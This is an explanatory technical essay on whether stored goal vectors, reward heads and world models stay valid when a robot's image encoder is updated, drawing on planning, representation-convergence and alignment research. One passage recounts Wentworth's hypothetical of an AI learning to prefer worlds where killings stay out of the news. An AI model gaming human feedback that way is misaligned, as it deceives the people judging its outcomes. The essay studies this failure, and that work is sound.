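The valve robot compared its current view with the saved goal and took whatever action brought the two closer. That works only if every useful action brings an immediate improvement. A robot that has to put down a tool before it can grip the valve needs to look further ahead, and it can do this with a *world model*. This is a network d that takes an embedding and an action and predicts the next embedding. Training minimises

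|d(φ(x_t), a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})|²

over recorded sequences of pictures x and actions a. Planning then works like this:

1. The encoder turns the current picture into z₀ and the goal picture into z_g.
2. The software proposes many sequences of actions, at first more or less at random.
3. For each sequence, the world model predicts the next embedding, then the one after that from its own prediction, and so on for H steps.
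4. The software scores each sequence by the squared distance between the last prediction and z_g. It then tries new sequences similar to the best ones.
5. The robot carries out the start of the best sequence, takes a new picture and plans again.

*DINO-WM* (2024) plans towards goal pictures in this way. From the same starting picture, it planned towards several goals, both in a maze and in a block-pushing task.

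To see how an encoder update affects such a planner, suppose each "close" action in the valve example turns the valve a third of the way, and the old encoder places the valve's positions on a straight line from open, (1, 0), to shut, (0, 1). The old world model has learned that each "close" action adds (−⅓, ⅓) to the embedding. The new encoder rotates the space by 90 degrees, so open is at (0, 1), shut is at (−1, 0), and each "close" action now adds (−⅓, −⅓). The table shows the squared distance to the goal that the software calculates for two plans that start from an open valve.

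| Plan | Old goal, old world model | New goal, old world model | New goal, new world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Close the valve (three actions) | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The software chooses the plan with the smaller distance, so in the first two columns the robot leaves the gas on. Re-encoding the goal corrected the target, but the old world model still predicts that closing the valve moves its embedding from (0, 1) to (−1, 2), further from the goal. The robot shuts the valve only once it has a new world model too.

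A backward map, or an encoder trained to be compatible, would solve both problems. The map would convert the embedding of each new picture into the old space, where the old goal and the old world model are still correct. An agent's developer probably gains more from keeping the world model usable than from keeping the goals usable, because re-encoding the goals takes seconds, while a new world model needs the recorded experience and another training run.

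### How errors grow during a plan

No real map is exact, and planning is more sensitive to errors than search. A search compares a query with the gallery once, while a planner feeds each prediction back into the world model. If the world model enlarges any error by 20% per step, an error of 0.05 in the first embedding grows to 0.31 after ten steps.

Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, studied this problem by training planning agents on clean pictures and testing them under seven kinds of visual disturbance, such as a changed background. The encoder's weights stay the same, but the embeddings of familiar scenes shift and the world model doesn't adjust, much as it wouldn't after an encoder update. TD-MPC2, the planner they started from, had a lower average score than any of the seven other existing methods, both on simulated walking and balancing tasks (599) and on simulated robot-arm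 tasks (40).

Their own method, VIGOR, scored 778 and 132. During training, it alters some pictures strongly and others only slightly, and adds two losses:

- The *prediction loss* trains the world model to predict the embedding of the next picture correctly even if someone has altered the current one.
- The *encoder loss* pulls the embedding of a strongly altered picture towards that of the slightly altered version.

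Park and colleagues added the encoder loss because the prediction loss also acts on the encoder and can cause a distortion they call *encoder drift*. They then removed each loss in turn and measured the average score under disturbance on two tasks of each kind.

| Version | Walking and balancing tasks | Robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 822.5 | 238.3 |
| Without the encoder loss | 770.2 | 211.0 |
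| Without the prediction loss | 734.3 | 111.1 |
| Without either | 626.5 | 79.2 |

Without the encoder loss, the scores fell by 6% and 11%. Without the prediction loss, the robot-arm score fell by more than half, so most of the damage there came from a world model that handled shifted embeddings badly. Scores varied a lot between tasks and disturbances (standard deviations of about 80 to 340), so the smaller differences are less certain.

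This is only indirect evidence about encoder updates, because both losses compare versions of a picture under the current encoder, not under an old and a new one. VIGOR also trains its encoder, world model and value estimates together, and its agents maximise a learned reward rather than try to reach a saved goal.

### Freezing the encoder

The usual way to avoid these problems is to keep the encoder fixed. *DINO-WM* freezes DINOv2, a vision network that Meta had already trained on a large set of images, and trains only the world model on top of it. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) also freezes its encoder, which was trained on video, and trains a second network on top to predict the effects of a robot arm's actions.

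With a frozen encoder, an engineer can save a goal vector today and use it next year. The engineer can also keep training the world model on new recordings without affecting saved goals, because the model still makes its predictions in the same space.

A frozen encoder can't improve as the agent trains. If it gives a shut valve and a nearly shut valve the same vector, training the world model won't separate them. A developer who later replaces DINOv2 with DINOv3 still has to re-encode the goals and retrain the world model, or fit a map between the two encoders' embeddings and accept its errors.

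Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025) point out in *Imagine Beyond!* that work with pretrained encoders usually assumes that suitable training data is already available. That assumption fails for an agent whose surroundings nobody has photographed yet.

### Encoders that learn along with the agent

An agent exploring unknown surroundings can train its encoder on what it sees, so the encoder changes while goals are in use. An early example is RIG (reinforcement learning with imagined goals), which Nair and colleagues introduced in 2018. Its encoder is one half of a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks that compress a picture into a short vector and rebuild the picture from it. The agent draws a random vector as its goal and acts until the embedding of its current view is close enough to that vector or time runs out. The encoder then trains on the pictures the agent collected along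 the way.

Castanet and colleagues tested RIG and their successor to it, DRAG, in four simulated mazes and on a robot arm surrounded by walls. They updated the encoder every 5,000 steps at first and every 10,000 steps later, about 430 times in a run of four million steps. Each goal in the mazes lasts for one attempt of at most 50 steps, so hardly any goal vector is still in use when the encoder changes.

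The *policy* stays in use after the encoder is updated. This network takes the current embedding and the goal embedding and outputs an action. It may have learned that a certain goal vector means the top right corner of the maze, but after the next update the same vector could mean a spot behind a wall. Castanet and colleagues say this shift in the meaning of the codes the agent receives destabilises learning.

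Their remedy is to give the policy embeddings from a delayed copy of the encoder. With φ for the weights of the encoder in training and φ̂ for those of the copy, each update is

φ̂ ← (1 − τ) φ̂ + τ φ.

Castanet and colleagues compared several values of τ, the weight on the newest encoder when the policy's copy is updated, over six runs each. (The paper prints the weights on the newest encoder and the old copy the other way round, but its description of τ = 1 as "no smoothing" fits only the order used here.) With τ = 1, the policy always gets the newest encoder, and its success was less stable. With τ = 0.01, the copy changed too slowly, and τ = 0.05 gave a good balance. This comparison comes closer than VIGOR's to isolating the effect of an encoder update, since the encoder trains in the same way each time and only the speed at which its changes reach the policy differs.

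It is unclear how slowly the copy changes at the best setting, because the paper's text and pseudocode give different update frequencies. At τ = 0.05, the copy needs about 14 updates to cover half of a change in the encoder. The text describes one update after each round of encoder training, so this would take about 140,000 agent steps. The pseudocode updates the copy after every batch, and each round has 500 batches, so the copy would catch up almost completely within a single round.

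Reducing how much an encoder changes shouldn't become a goal in itself. Castanet and colleagues measured how far the embeddings of a fixed set of pictures moved between updates. In RIG, the movement fell almost to zero because the agent had stopped reaching new places and the encoder had nothing new to learn. DRAG gives more weight to pictures that the autoencoder models badly, which mostly come from places the agent rarely visits. Its embeddings kept moving, and the agent reached about 80% of test goals spread evenly over the environment, while RIG stayed below 60% even with the best added rule for choosing goals.

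A goal counted as reached only if the agent's true position was close to it, for example within 0.15 units in a maze 6 units wide. During training, the agent's reward depends on the distance between two embeddings, so the agent can earn it in the wrong place if the encoder gives two places similar embeddings. The true position doesn't depend on any encoder, so scores from before and after an update can be compared directly. A test of stored goals would need a measure like this.

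RIG's imagined goals also have no source photograph for the operator to encode again. But an autoencoder, unlike other encoders, has a second network that can turn a goal vector into a picture, which Castanet and colleagues use to illustrate their goals. An operator could therefore rebuild pictures of all the saved goals before retiring the old model, and encode those pictures with the new one. Castanet and colleagues don't test this, and the pictures would lose any detail that the old model blurs, such as whether a valve is fully shut.

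### Re-encoding an archive after every update

Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, combine re-encoding with a penalty that limits how far the encoder moves. Their system, TeLAPA, is for agents that learn one task after another. After each task, it makes small random changes to the trained policy and keeps up to 384 variants that still succeed but behave differently. Each variant has an eight-number vector, the average embedding of its recorded attempts at the task.

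When a new task arrives, the software uses these vectors to pick a varied shortlist from all the archives. It then gives each policy on the list a short trial and starts training from the most promising one. For the shortlist to be varied, the vectors have to be comparable, but the encoder that produces them also learns from each new task. TeLAPA therefore does the following after each one:

1. It saves a frozen copy of the encoder.
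2. It trains the encoder for 700 steps on new and old attempts, with a contrastive loss that keeps different attempts apart.
3. During this training, a penalty discourages any change in the direction or length of the embeddings of selected old attempts, called *anchors*. The frozen copy provides the target.
4. It recomputes the vector of every archived policy from the recorded attempts. If too many recordings are missing, it runs those policies again to make new ones.

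The penalty in step 3 is a compatibility loss, close to the distance penalty that Shen and colleagues tried on faces. Step 4 is a full backfill, so the penalty doesn't have to make old vectors usable. All the encoder work, including training, took 2.6 hours of a 20-hour run.

Lillo and Cheney compared TeLAPA with a version whose encoder stays frozen. The agent had to fetch objects or unlock doors in small grid worlds, and it went through each sequence of tasks twice. The table shows the average success rate over 20 runs.

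| Test | Frozen encoder | Updated encoder, re-encoded archive |
|---|---|---|
| Five tasks, easy to hard | 0.507 | 0.706 |
| Five tasks, hard to easy | 0.890 | 0.903 |
| Five tasks, mixed order | 0.915 | 0.927 |
| Eight tasks | 0.573 | 0.687 |
| With an added reward for exploring | 0.668 | 0.681 |

Updating the encoder clearly helped in two of the five tests. In the first, much of the difference came from the hardest task, a maze with a hidden key. On its second visit, the agent succeeded 99% of the time with the updated encoder and 51% with the frozen one. In the other three tests, the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Two of those left little room for improvement, since the agent already succeeded about 90% of the time with the frozen encoder.

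The table measures the benefit of letting an encoder keep learning when the agent has kept its records. It doesn't measure the damage that stale vectors do, because neither version has any. The frozen encoder never makes its vectors stale, and the other version replaces all of its vectors. To measure that damage, Lillo and Cheney would have needed a third version that updates the encoder and leaves the archive unchanged.

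TeLAPA also tolerates bad vectors better than an agent with a stored goal does. It uses vectors only to choose which policies to try, and the trials then show which ones work, so a wrong vector makes the shortlist a little worse. The valve robot has no such check, because its goal vector alone determines what counts as success. TeLAPA can replace a lost recording by running the policy again, but a robot can't recreate a lost photograph of the state its engineer had in mind.

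None of these studies includes the experiment that would settle the question for stored goals. Researchers would save a set of goal vectors, replace the encoder, and compare the agent's success using the stale vectors, re-encoded vectors, mapped vectors, and a new encoder trained to be compatible with the old one. They would need to do this with both the old world model or policy and a retrained one, because the valve example shows that a correct goal can fail with an outdated world model.

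### A reward stored as one vector

A goal embedding stands for a single state, but many tasks are about preferring some states to others. *Forward-backward representations*, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, can store such a preference as one vector too. The agent first explores without any reward and trains two networks:

- B(s) is an embedding of the state s, so B is the encoder here.
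- F(s, a, z) is a vector that summarises where the agent will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy z. The vector z is a label that selects one of many policies.

Training makes the dot product F(s, a, z) · B(s′) estimate how often the agent will visit a state s′ in the future, relative to how common s′ is in the data, with later visits counting less. To get the total future reward, multiply each state's visits by its reward r(s′) and average over the data. F is the same for every s′, so it can come out of the average:

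average of r(s′) F · B(s′) = F · (average of r(s′) B(s′)).

The part in brackets is the *task vector*, z_r, which contains all the information about the reward that the agent needs. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z_r) · z_r, with no further training. If the reward is zero everywhere except in one state, z_r points in the direction of that state's embedding, so a stored goal is a special case of a task vector.

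Suppose half the labelled states show a shut valve and have a reward of 1, and the other half show an open valve and have a reward of 0. With the old encoder, the task vector is half of (0, 1), which is (0, 0.5). After the 90-degree rotation, the correct task vector is (−0.5, 0). The old vector now points towards the open valve, so an agent following it would open the valve.

Training doesn't prevent such a rotation, because F and B appear only in dot products with each other. If the engineers still have the labelled states, they can recompute the task vector by running those states through the new B and averaging again. Unlike a reward head, the task vector needs no fitting. But F is tied to the old B, as a world model is tied to its encoder, so the engineers also have to train a new F.

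If the labels are gone, a map can sometimes replace them. Developers usually train B so that the average of B(s) B(s)ᵀ is close to the identity matrix. The best linear estimate of a lost label is then B_old(s) · z_old. Using these estimates in place of the labels gives

z_new = [average of B_new(s) B_old(s)ᵀ] z_old.

The matrix in brackets is an alignment map. Apart from its scale, it is the transpose of the matrix M from which Schönemann's method finds the best rotation. If the new space is an exact rotation of the old one, the alignment map equals that rotation. To compute it, the engineers need a sample of unlabelled states, the new encoder, and either the old encoder or the old embeddings of those states.

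The estimates contain only what the old encoder could express. Suppose it gave shut and half-open valves the same vector, the two were equally common, and people had labelled shut valves 1 and half-open valves 0. The estimated label for both is then 0.5. Even if the new encoder separates them perfectly, the mapped task vector won't lead the agent to prefer a shut valve to a half-open one, while the original labels would.

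## Does a compatible embedding still refer to the same thing?

After an encoder update, researchers can check whether a search still finds the right pictures, or whether a reward head still ranks situations correctly. A stored goal also has a reward referent, the state of the world that people meant when they saved it. A robot can score every familiar picture as before and still pursue a state that nobody intended. This can happen when the new encoder separates things that the old one merged, when the old vector was wrong from the start, when a planner reaches states whose scores are too high, or when the concept behind the goal doesn't fit the new model. Retrieval research has evidence on the first two causes. The case for the last two relies mostly on arithmetic, small worked examples and comparisons between encoders.

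### Two things stored as one vector

Suppose an engineer photographs a mug to show a kitchen robot what to fetch, and the robot's software stores the photo's embedding as the goal. The old encoder gives mugs and drinking glasses the same vector, while the new one puts mugs at (1, 0) and glasses at (0, 1). A map from the old space to the new one returns one output for each input, so it would send the stored goal to the same point whether she had photographed a mug or a glass.

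A forward map fitted by least squares will still return a vector, the average of the new vectors of all the sample items that shared the old one. With equal numbers of mugs and glasses in the sample, the stored goal becomes (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.71 with both. If 80% of them are mugs, the goal becomes (0.8, 0.2), and its cosine is 0.97 with mugs and 0.24 with glasses. The robot then fetches a mug, but only because the sample contained more mugs. A backward map avoids this guess because it sends new pictures of mugs and of glasses to the same old vector. The robot then accepts either, as it did before the update, and doesn't benefit from the new encoder's ability to tell them apart.

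The engineer can avoid the problem by re-encoding her photograph. It shows a mug, so the new goal is (1, 0). But perhaps she wanted any clean drinking vessel and happened to photograph a mug. With the old encoder, the robot also brought glasses, and people may have been happy with them. With the re-encoded goal, it stops bringing glasses, so the update has narrowed the goal though nobody decided to narrow it.

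Philosophers call this kind of ambiguity the *disjunction problem*. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies the problem, as Jerry Fodor posed it, to neural networks. Suppose a horse in poor light triggers the same brain state as a dog. The state's causes can't determine whether it means "dog" or "dog or horse in poor light", because both animals cause it. One influential answer is that a state gets its meaning from its function in the larger system. Ruth Millikan traced that function to evolution, while Nicholas Shea allows functions that come from learning and from a stable record of success.

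Landau and Keren write about large models, not stored goals, but the answer suggests what an operator should look for. If people accepted glasses from the robot for months, the goal was probably "something to drink from", and if they sent the glasses back, it was "mug". A newly mapped or re-encoded vector has no such history of use, so someone has to transfer the evidence from the old one. It would have been easier to settle the question when the engineer saved the goal, by adding a few labelled examples or a note saying "a mug, not a glass".

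### Mistakes that carry over

Suppose an engineer trained the valve robot's reward head on photographs in which every shut valve was in daylight and every open valve in lamplight. The head may have learned to reward daylight, and nobody would notice because it scores every training example correctly. With a perfect map, or a new encoder that agrees perfectly with the old one, the head would still reward the robot for daylight.

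Measuring agreement between two encoders can't reveal a mistake they share. Landau and Keren point out that the usual measures compare how two models arrange the same inputs, which doesn't distinguish correct responses from errors. If both encoders place a badly lit horse among the dogs, they agree on that image even though both are wrong.

Search researchers have a good answer to this, because Shen and colleagues' empirical criterion compares results with labels rather than with the old encoder's results. Stored goals and reward heads need similar labelled test cases. The table compares two possible updates in an invented example where people have labelled 100 pictures of valves.

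| Version | Same answer as the old head | Right according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Old head | 100 | 90 |
| Update A, which copies every old answer | 100 | 90 |
| Update B, which fixes 9 errors and adds 3 | 88 | 96 |

An operator who measured only agreement would choose A, but B does better against the labels. The three new errors (negative flips) still need checking. If one of them is an open valve that the head now classifies as shut, the operator might reasonably keep A.

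The test cases have to include situations where the goal and a likely shortcut give different answers, such as shut valves at night and open valves at noon. Another hundred daylight pictures of shut valves would not reveal the shortcut. If the cases are a random sample, 300 right answers in a row show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, but only for the kinds of situation in the sample. The labels should also come from something more reliable than a person looking at the same picture, such as a flow meter, because a valve can look shut and still leak.

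### Small errors and long searches

Every real map has errors, and a planner can make their effect much worse. Suppose the score of each possible outcome is its true score plus an independent, normally distributed map error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. The largest of 10 errors averages about 0.08, the largest of 1,000 about 0.16, and the largest of a million about 0.24. A planner picks the outcome with the highest score, so it tends to pick one with a large positive error.

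In the valve example, suppose the true score is 0.90 for the one plan that shuts the valve and 0.70 for every plan that leaves it half open. The table shows what happens as the planner considers more of the half-open plans.

| Half-open plans considered | Average score of the best one | Chance that it beats the shut valve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.78 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 24% |
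| 1 million | 0.94 | 80% |

The map is equally accurate in every row, and only the length of the search differs.

A short derivation shows how fast the effect can grow. Let m be the largest of N errors e₁, …, e_N, let σ be their standard deviation and let t be any positive number. Then

exp(t · E[m]) ≤ E[exp(t m)] ≤ Σ E[exp(t e_i)] = N exp(t²σ²/2).

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards. The second holds because exp(t m) is one of the positive terms in the sum. Taking logarithms and choosing t = √(2 log N)/σ gives

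E[m] ≤ σ √(2 log N).

With σ = 0.05, the limit is 0.19 for 1,000 options and 0.26 for a million. The limit holds even if the errors aren't independent. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) applies a bound of the same form to comparisons between networks. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. The best match improves with the number of pairs even when the networks have nothing in common, so deeper networks look more alike than they are.

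The best reply to the worry about search is that the average largest error grows slowly with the number of options. Going from a thousand options to a million raises it by only half, and a map whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.03 instead of 0.05 would more than cancel the increase. Errors on similar states are also usually similar, so a thousand variations of one plan don't produce a thousand independent errors.

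The problem is also worse for real planners because map errors may have more extreme values than a normal distribution, and planners don't pick their options at random. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical planner that scores 50 sequences of actions in each of 30 rounds, or 1,500 each time it plans. Each round builds on the best sequences from the previous one, so if the map overrates some region of the space, later rounds can concentrate there.

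A search engine also returns the highest-scoring item out of perhaps a million, so the same statistics apply to it. But its gallery is fixed, so researchers can run labelled queries against all of it, and any overrated item that comes first counts as a wrong answer. The measured accuracy already includes the effect of choosing the best of a million, which is one reason maps can look good on small galleries and poor on large ones. A planner builds new options for every situation, so a test on 1,000 sampled states may contain none of the overrated states that a longer search would reach.

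A fair test therefore has to run the planner with its full search and judge the robot's end state without using the score. In operation, a second check with independent errors helps. If its errors also have a standard deviation of 0.05 and it requires a score of 0.80, a half-open valve with a true score of 0.70 passes 2.3% of the time, however long the planner searched. This protection disappears if the software keeps searching until some plan passes both tests. These figures are calculated from the stated assumptions, and an experiment with a real planner and encoder update could give quite different ones.

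### When the concept itself changes

A better model can also replace the terms in which people stated the goal. AI alignment researchers described this problem before stored embeddings became common. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent whose goal is a function U that gives a value to each state in its model of the world, or *ontology*. If the agent adopts a different ontology, U may no longer apply to anything in it, which De Blanc calls an *ontological crisis*. In his example, an agent with a classical physics model has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which the model defines through the movement of atoms. A quantum model may not contain atoms as basic objects, in which case the agent can't evaluate its goal.

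One way to avoid the problem is to define the agent's goal in terms of its sensory input, which doesn't change when its model does. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent care about what happens in the world, and the input is only a proxy for that. Instead, he looks for a function φ that translates each new state into old ones, and gives the new state the value U(φ(state)). A backward map into an old reward head has the same structure.

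De Blanc doesn't fit φ on pairs of old and new vectors. He requires the two models to simulate each other:

1. Translate a new state into the old model.
2. Predict the result of an action with the old model.
3. Translate the result back. It should match the new model's own prediction.
4. Do the same in the other direction, and require both models to predict the same sensory input.

A program adjusts φ and a second function, which translates the other way, until the mismatch is as small as it can make it.

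His test case is an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five. The best of ten runs of the program produced the translation below, which can map a state to a mixture of old states. The last column shows the values for a different goal, old cell 3, which de Blanc doesn't discuss.

| New cell | Old cell | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old cell 3 |
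|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, which is surely what its programmer wanted. The other goal is harder to translate because old cell 3 was both the third from the left and the one next to the right end. In the longer corridor these are cells 3 and 4, and the translation favours cell 4 whichever the programmer meant. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models.

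John Wentworth described a related difficulty in his 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem*. De Blanc considers one agent that changes its model, while Wentworth considers a person and an AI whose models differ from the start. People care about things they infer but never observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. These are *latent variables* in the person's model, and the AI's model may contain nothing that corresponds to them. The AI predicts the world badly if it uses the person's model, but the person's values may not be defined in its own. In one of Wentworth's examples, a person cares about the happiness of ghosts, which the AI cannot help because they do not exist.

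In another of his examples, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low when they see mass graves on the news, so the AI learns to prefer worlds where killings stay out of the news. Labelled test cases for a stored goal have the same weakness if the people who label them see only what the camera sees.

Compatibility relates the old encoder to the new one, but a stored goal also depends on the engineer's idea of a shut valve. Suppose she assumed that a valve with its handle fully closed lets no gas through. A later model with better data distinguishes "handle closed" from "gas stopped". Her photograph shows a closed handle and fits both descriptions, so encoding it again can't settle which one she meant. She most likely meant "gas stopped", but the software can determine this only from her or from other evidence of what the valve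 is for.

Some concepts should survive a change of model better than others. Wentworth's example is "tree". Trees form a repeating pattern, and learning about one helps to predict others, so even an alien mind would have reason to notice them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into a theorem. The theorem concerns two models that make the same predictions about a pair of observations, each with a latent variable that accounts for everything the two observations have in common. The first model's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whatever the second's is, only if each observation alone determines the first model's variable. The temperature of a gas meets this condition, since it can be measured from a sample taken at either end of the container.

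Part of the proof is that the second model could use either observation as its latent variable, because each one accounts for everything the two have in common. A variable that is a function of every permitted latent variable must therefore be a function of each observation alone.

"The valve is shut" comes close to meeting the condition as long as the handle and the flow meter each show that it is shut. If the valve leaks, the condition fails, because the handle then indicates a shut valve and the meter an open one. The theorem concerns idealised probabilistic models, but it suggests a practical way to test a goal before an update, by checking whether two separate kinds of evidence agree on it.

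### Do good encoders converge?

The broadest reply to the worry about changing concepts is that good models may end up with similar concepts. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks trained with different data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They give three main reasons. Each extra task rules out some ways of representing the world, so a model that handles many tasks has fewer left. Larger networks are more likely to be able to learn the best representation. Networks also favour simple solutions, and larger networks do so more strongly, which narrows the choice further.

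Neighbour overlap measures how similar two models are by counting how many of each item's nearest neighbours are the same in both models' spaces. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike. Better language models also agreed more with vision models when compared on captions and the matching pictures. If models do converge as they improve, an encoder update should usually refine a concept such as "valve", not replace it. Convergence would not fix the orientation of the space, so stored goals would still need to be mapped into the new space or encoded again.

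*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. Gröger and colleagues dispute how much the models share. They corrected similarity scores for chance by shuffling the items of one model. The correction lowered the correlation between language models' ability and one common measure, which uses the similarities between all pairs of items, from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other but not on how far apart items are.

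Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question the evidence from neighbours too. Huh and colleagues had compared pictures and captions on only 1,024 items, where ten neighbours are about 1% of the collection. At that size, Koepke and colleagues found a neighbour overlap of 0.135 between a vision model and a language model, or fewer than two neighbours out of ten. With 15 million items, the overlap fell to 0.008. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

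Encoder updates usually stay within one kind of data, where the same study's results are more encouraging. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections. For DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, the pair closest to a real update, the rankings of distances between photos had a correlation of about 0.82. The two versions therefore largely agree, but an engineer couldn't assume that a goal's closest matches stay the same.

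In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, they join all the items into a tree with the shortest possible total length, then count the links that two models' trees share. This agreement survived the correction for chance and generally grew with the models' ability, but it weakened when they also required the shared links to have similar lengths.

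Shi, Han and colleagues (October 2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the studies disagree largely because their tests differ in strength. About 88% of the links the trees share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree test mostly repeats the neighbour test. They attribute the collapse on large collections at least partly to the fixed number of neighbours, which covers an ever smaller region as items are added. They also found that correcting for chance can itself remove a trend when researchers report the best pair of layers, though the trend kept its direction at a fixed layer. They therefore consider it an open question whether the whole geometry converges.

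For stored goals, the distinction between neighbours and distances matters more than the dispute about scale. If only neighbours carry over, the shut valve may still be the best match for a mapped goal, but a fixed threshold such as 0.95 or the relative size of two rewards may no longer be reliable. Convergence also has no bearing on what a person meant. Two identical encoders would give the engineer's photograph the same vector, which would not show whether she wanted a mug or any drinking vessel.

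Li and colleagues come closest to testing convergence in an agent. They trained world models on four kinds of frozen vision encoder: DINOv2, SigLIP, MAE and ResNet, which has a different architecture from the other three. During training, the SigLIP and MAE world models became more like the DINOv2 one, as measured by neighbour overlap, but the ResNet one did not clearly do so. The researchers then left out ResNet and joined the first three layers of one world model to the last three of another through small trained networks. They used the combined models to plan in two simulated navigation tasks.

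| First layers | Last layers | Success in PointMaze | Success in Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

On their own, the DINOv2 and SigLIP world models succeeded every time in PointMaze, and 90% and 86% of the time, respectively, in Wall. MAE's succeeded 88% of the time in PointMaze and 56% in Wall. Li and colleagues explain the failures in the last two rows by saying that a small map can align two spaces but "cannot supply missing planning-relevant transition factors". This is the mug-and-glass problem in a world model, since the later layers can't use a distinction that the earlier ones never passed on. The planner ran its full search in these tests, so exploiting map errors may also have lowered the success rates,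 and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the lost information.
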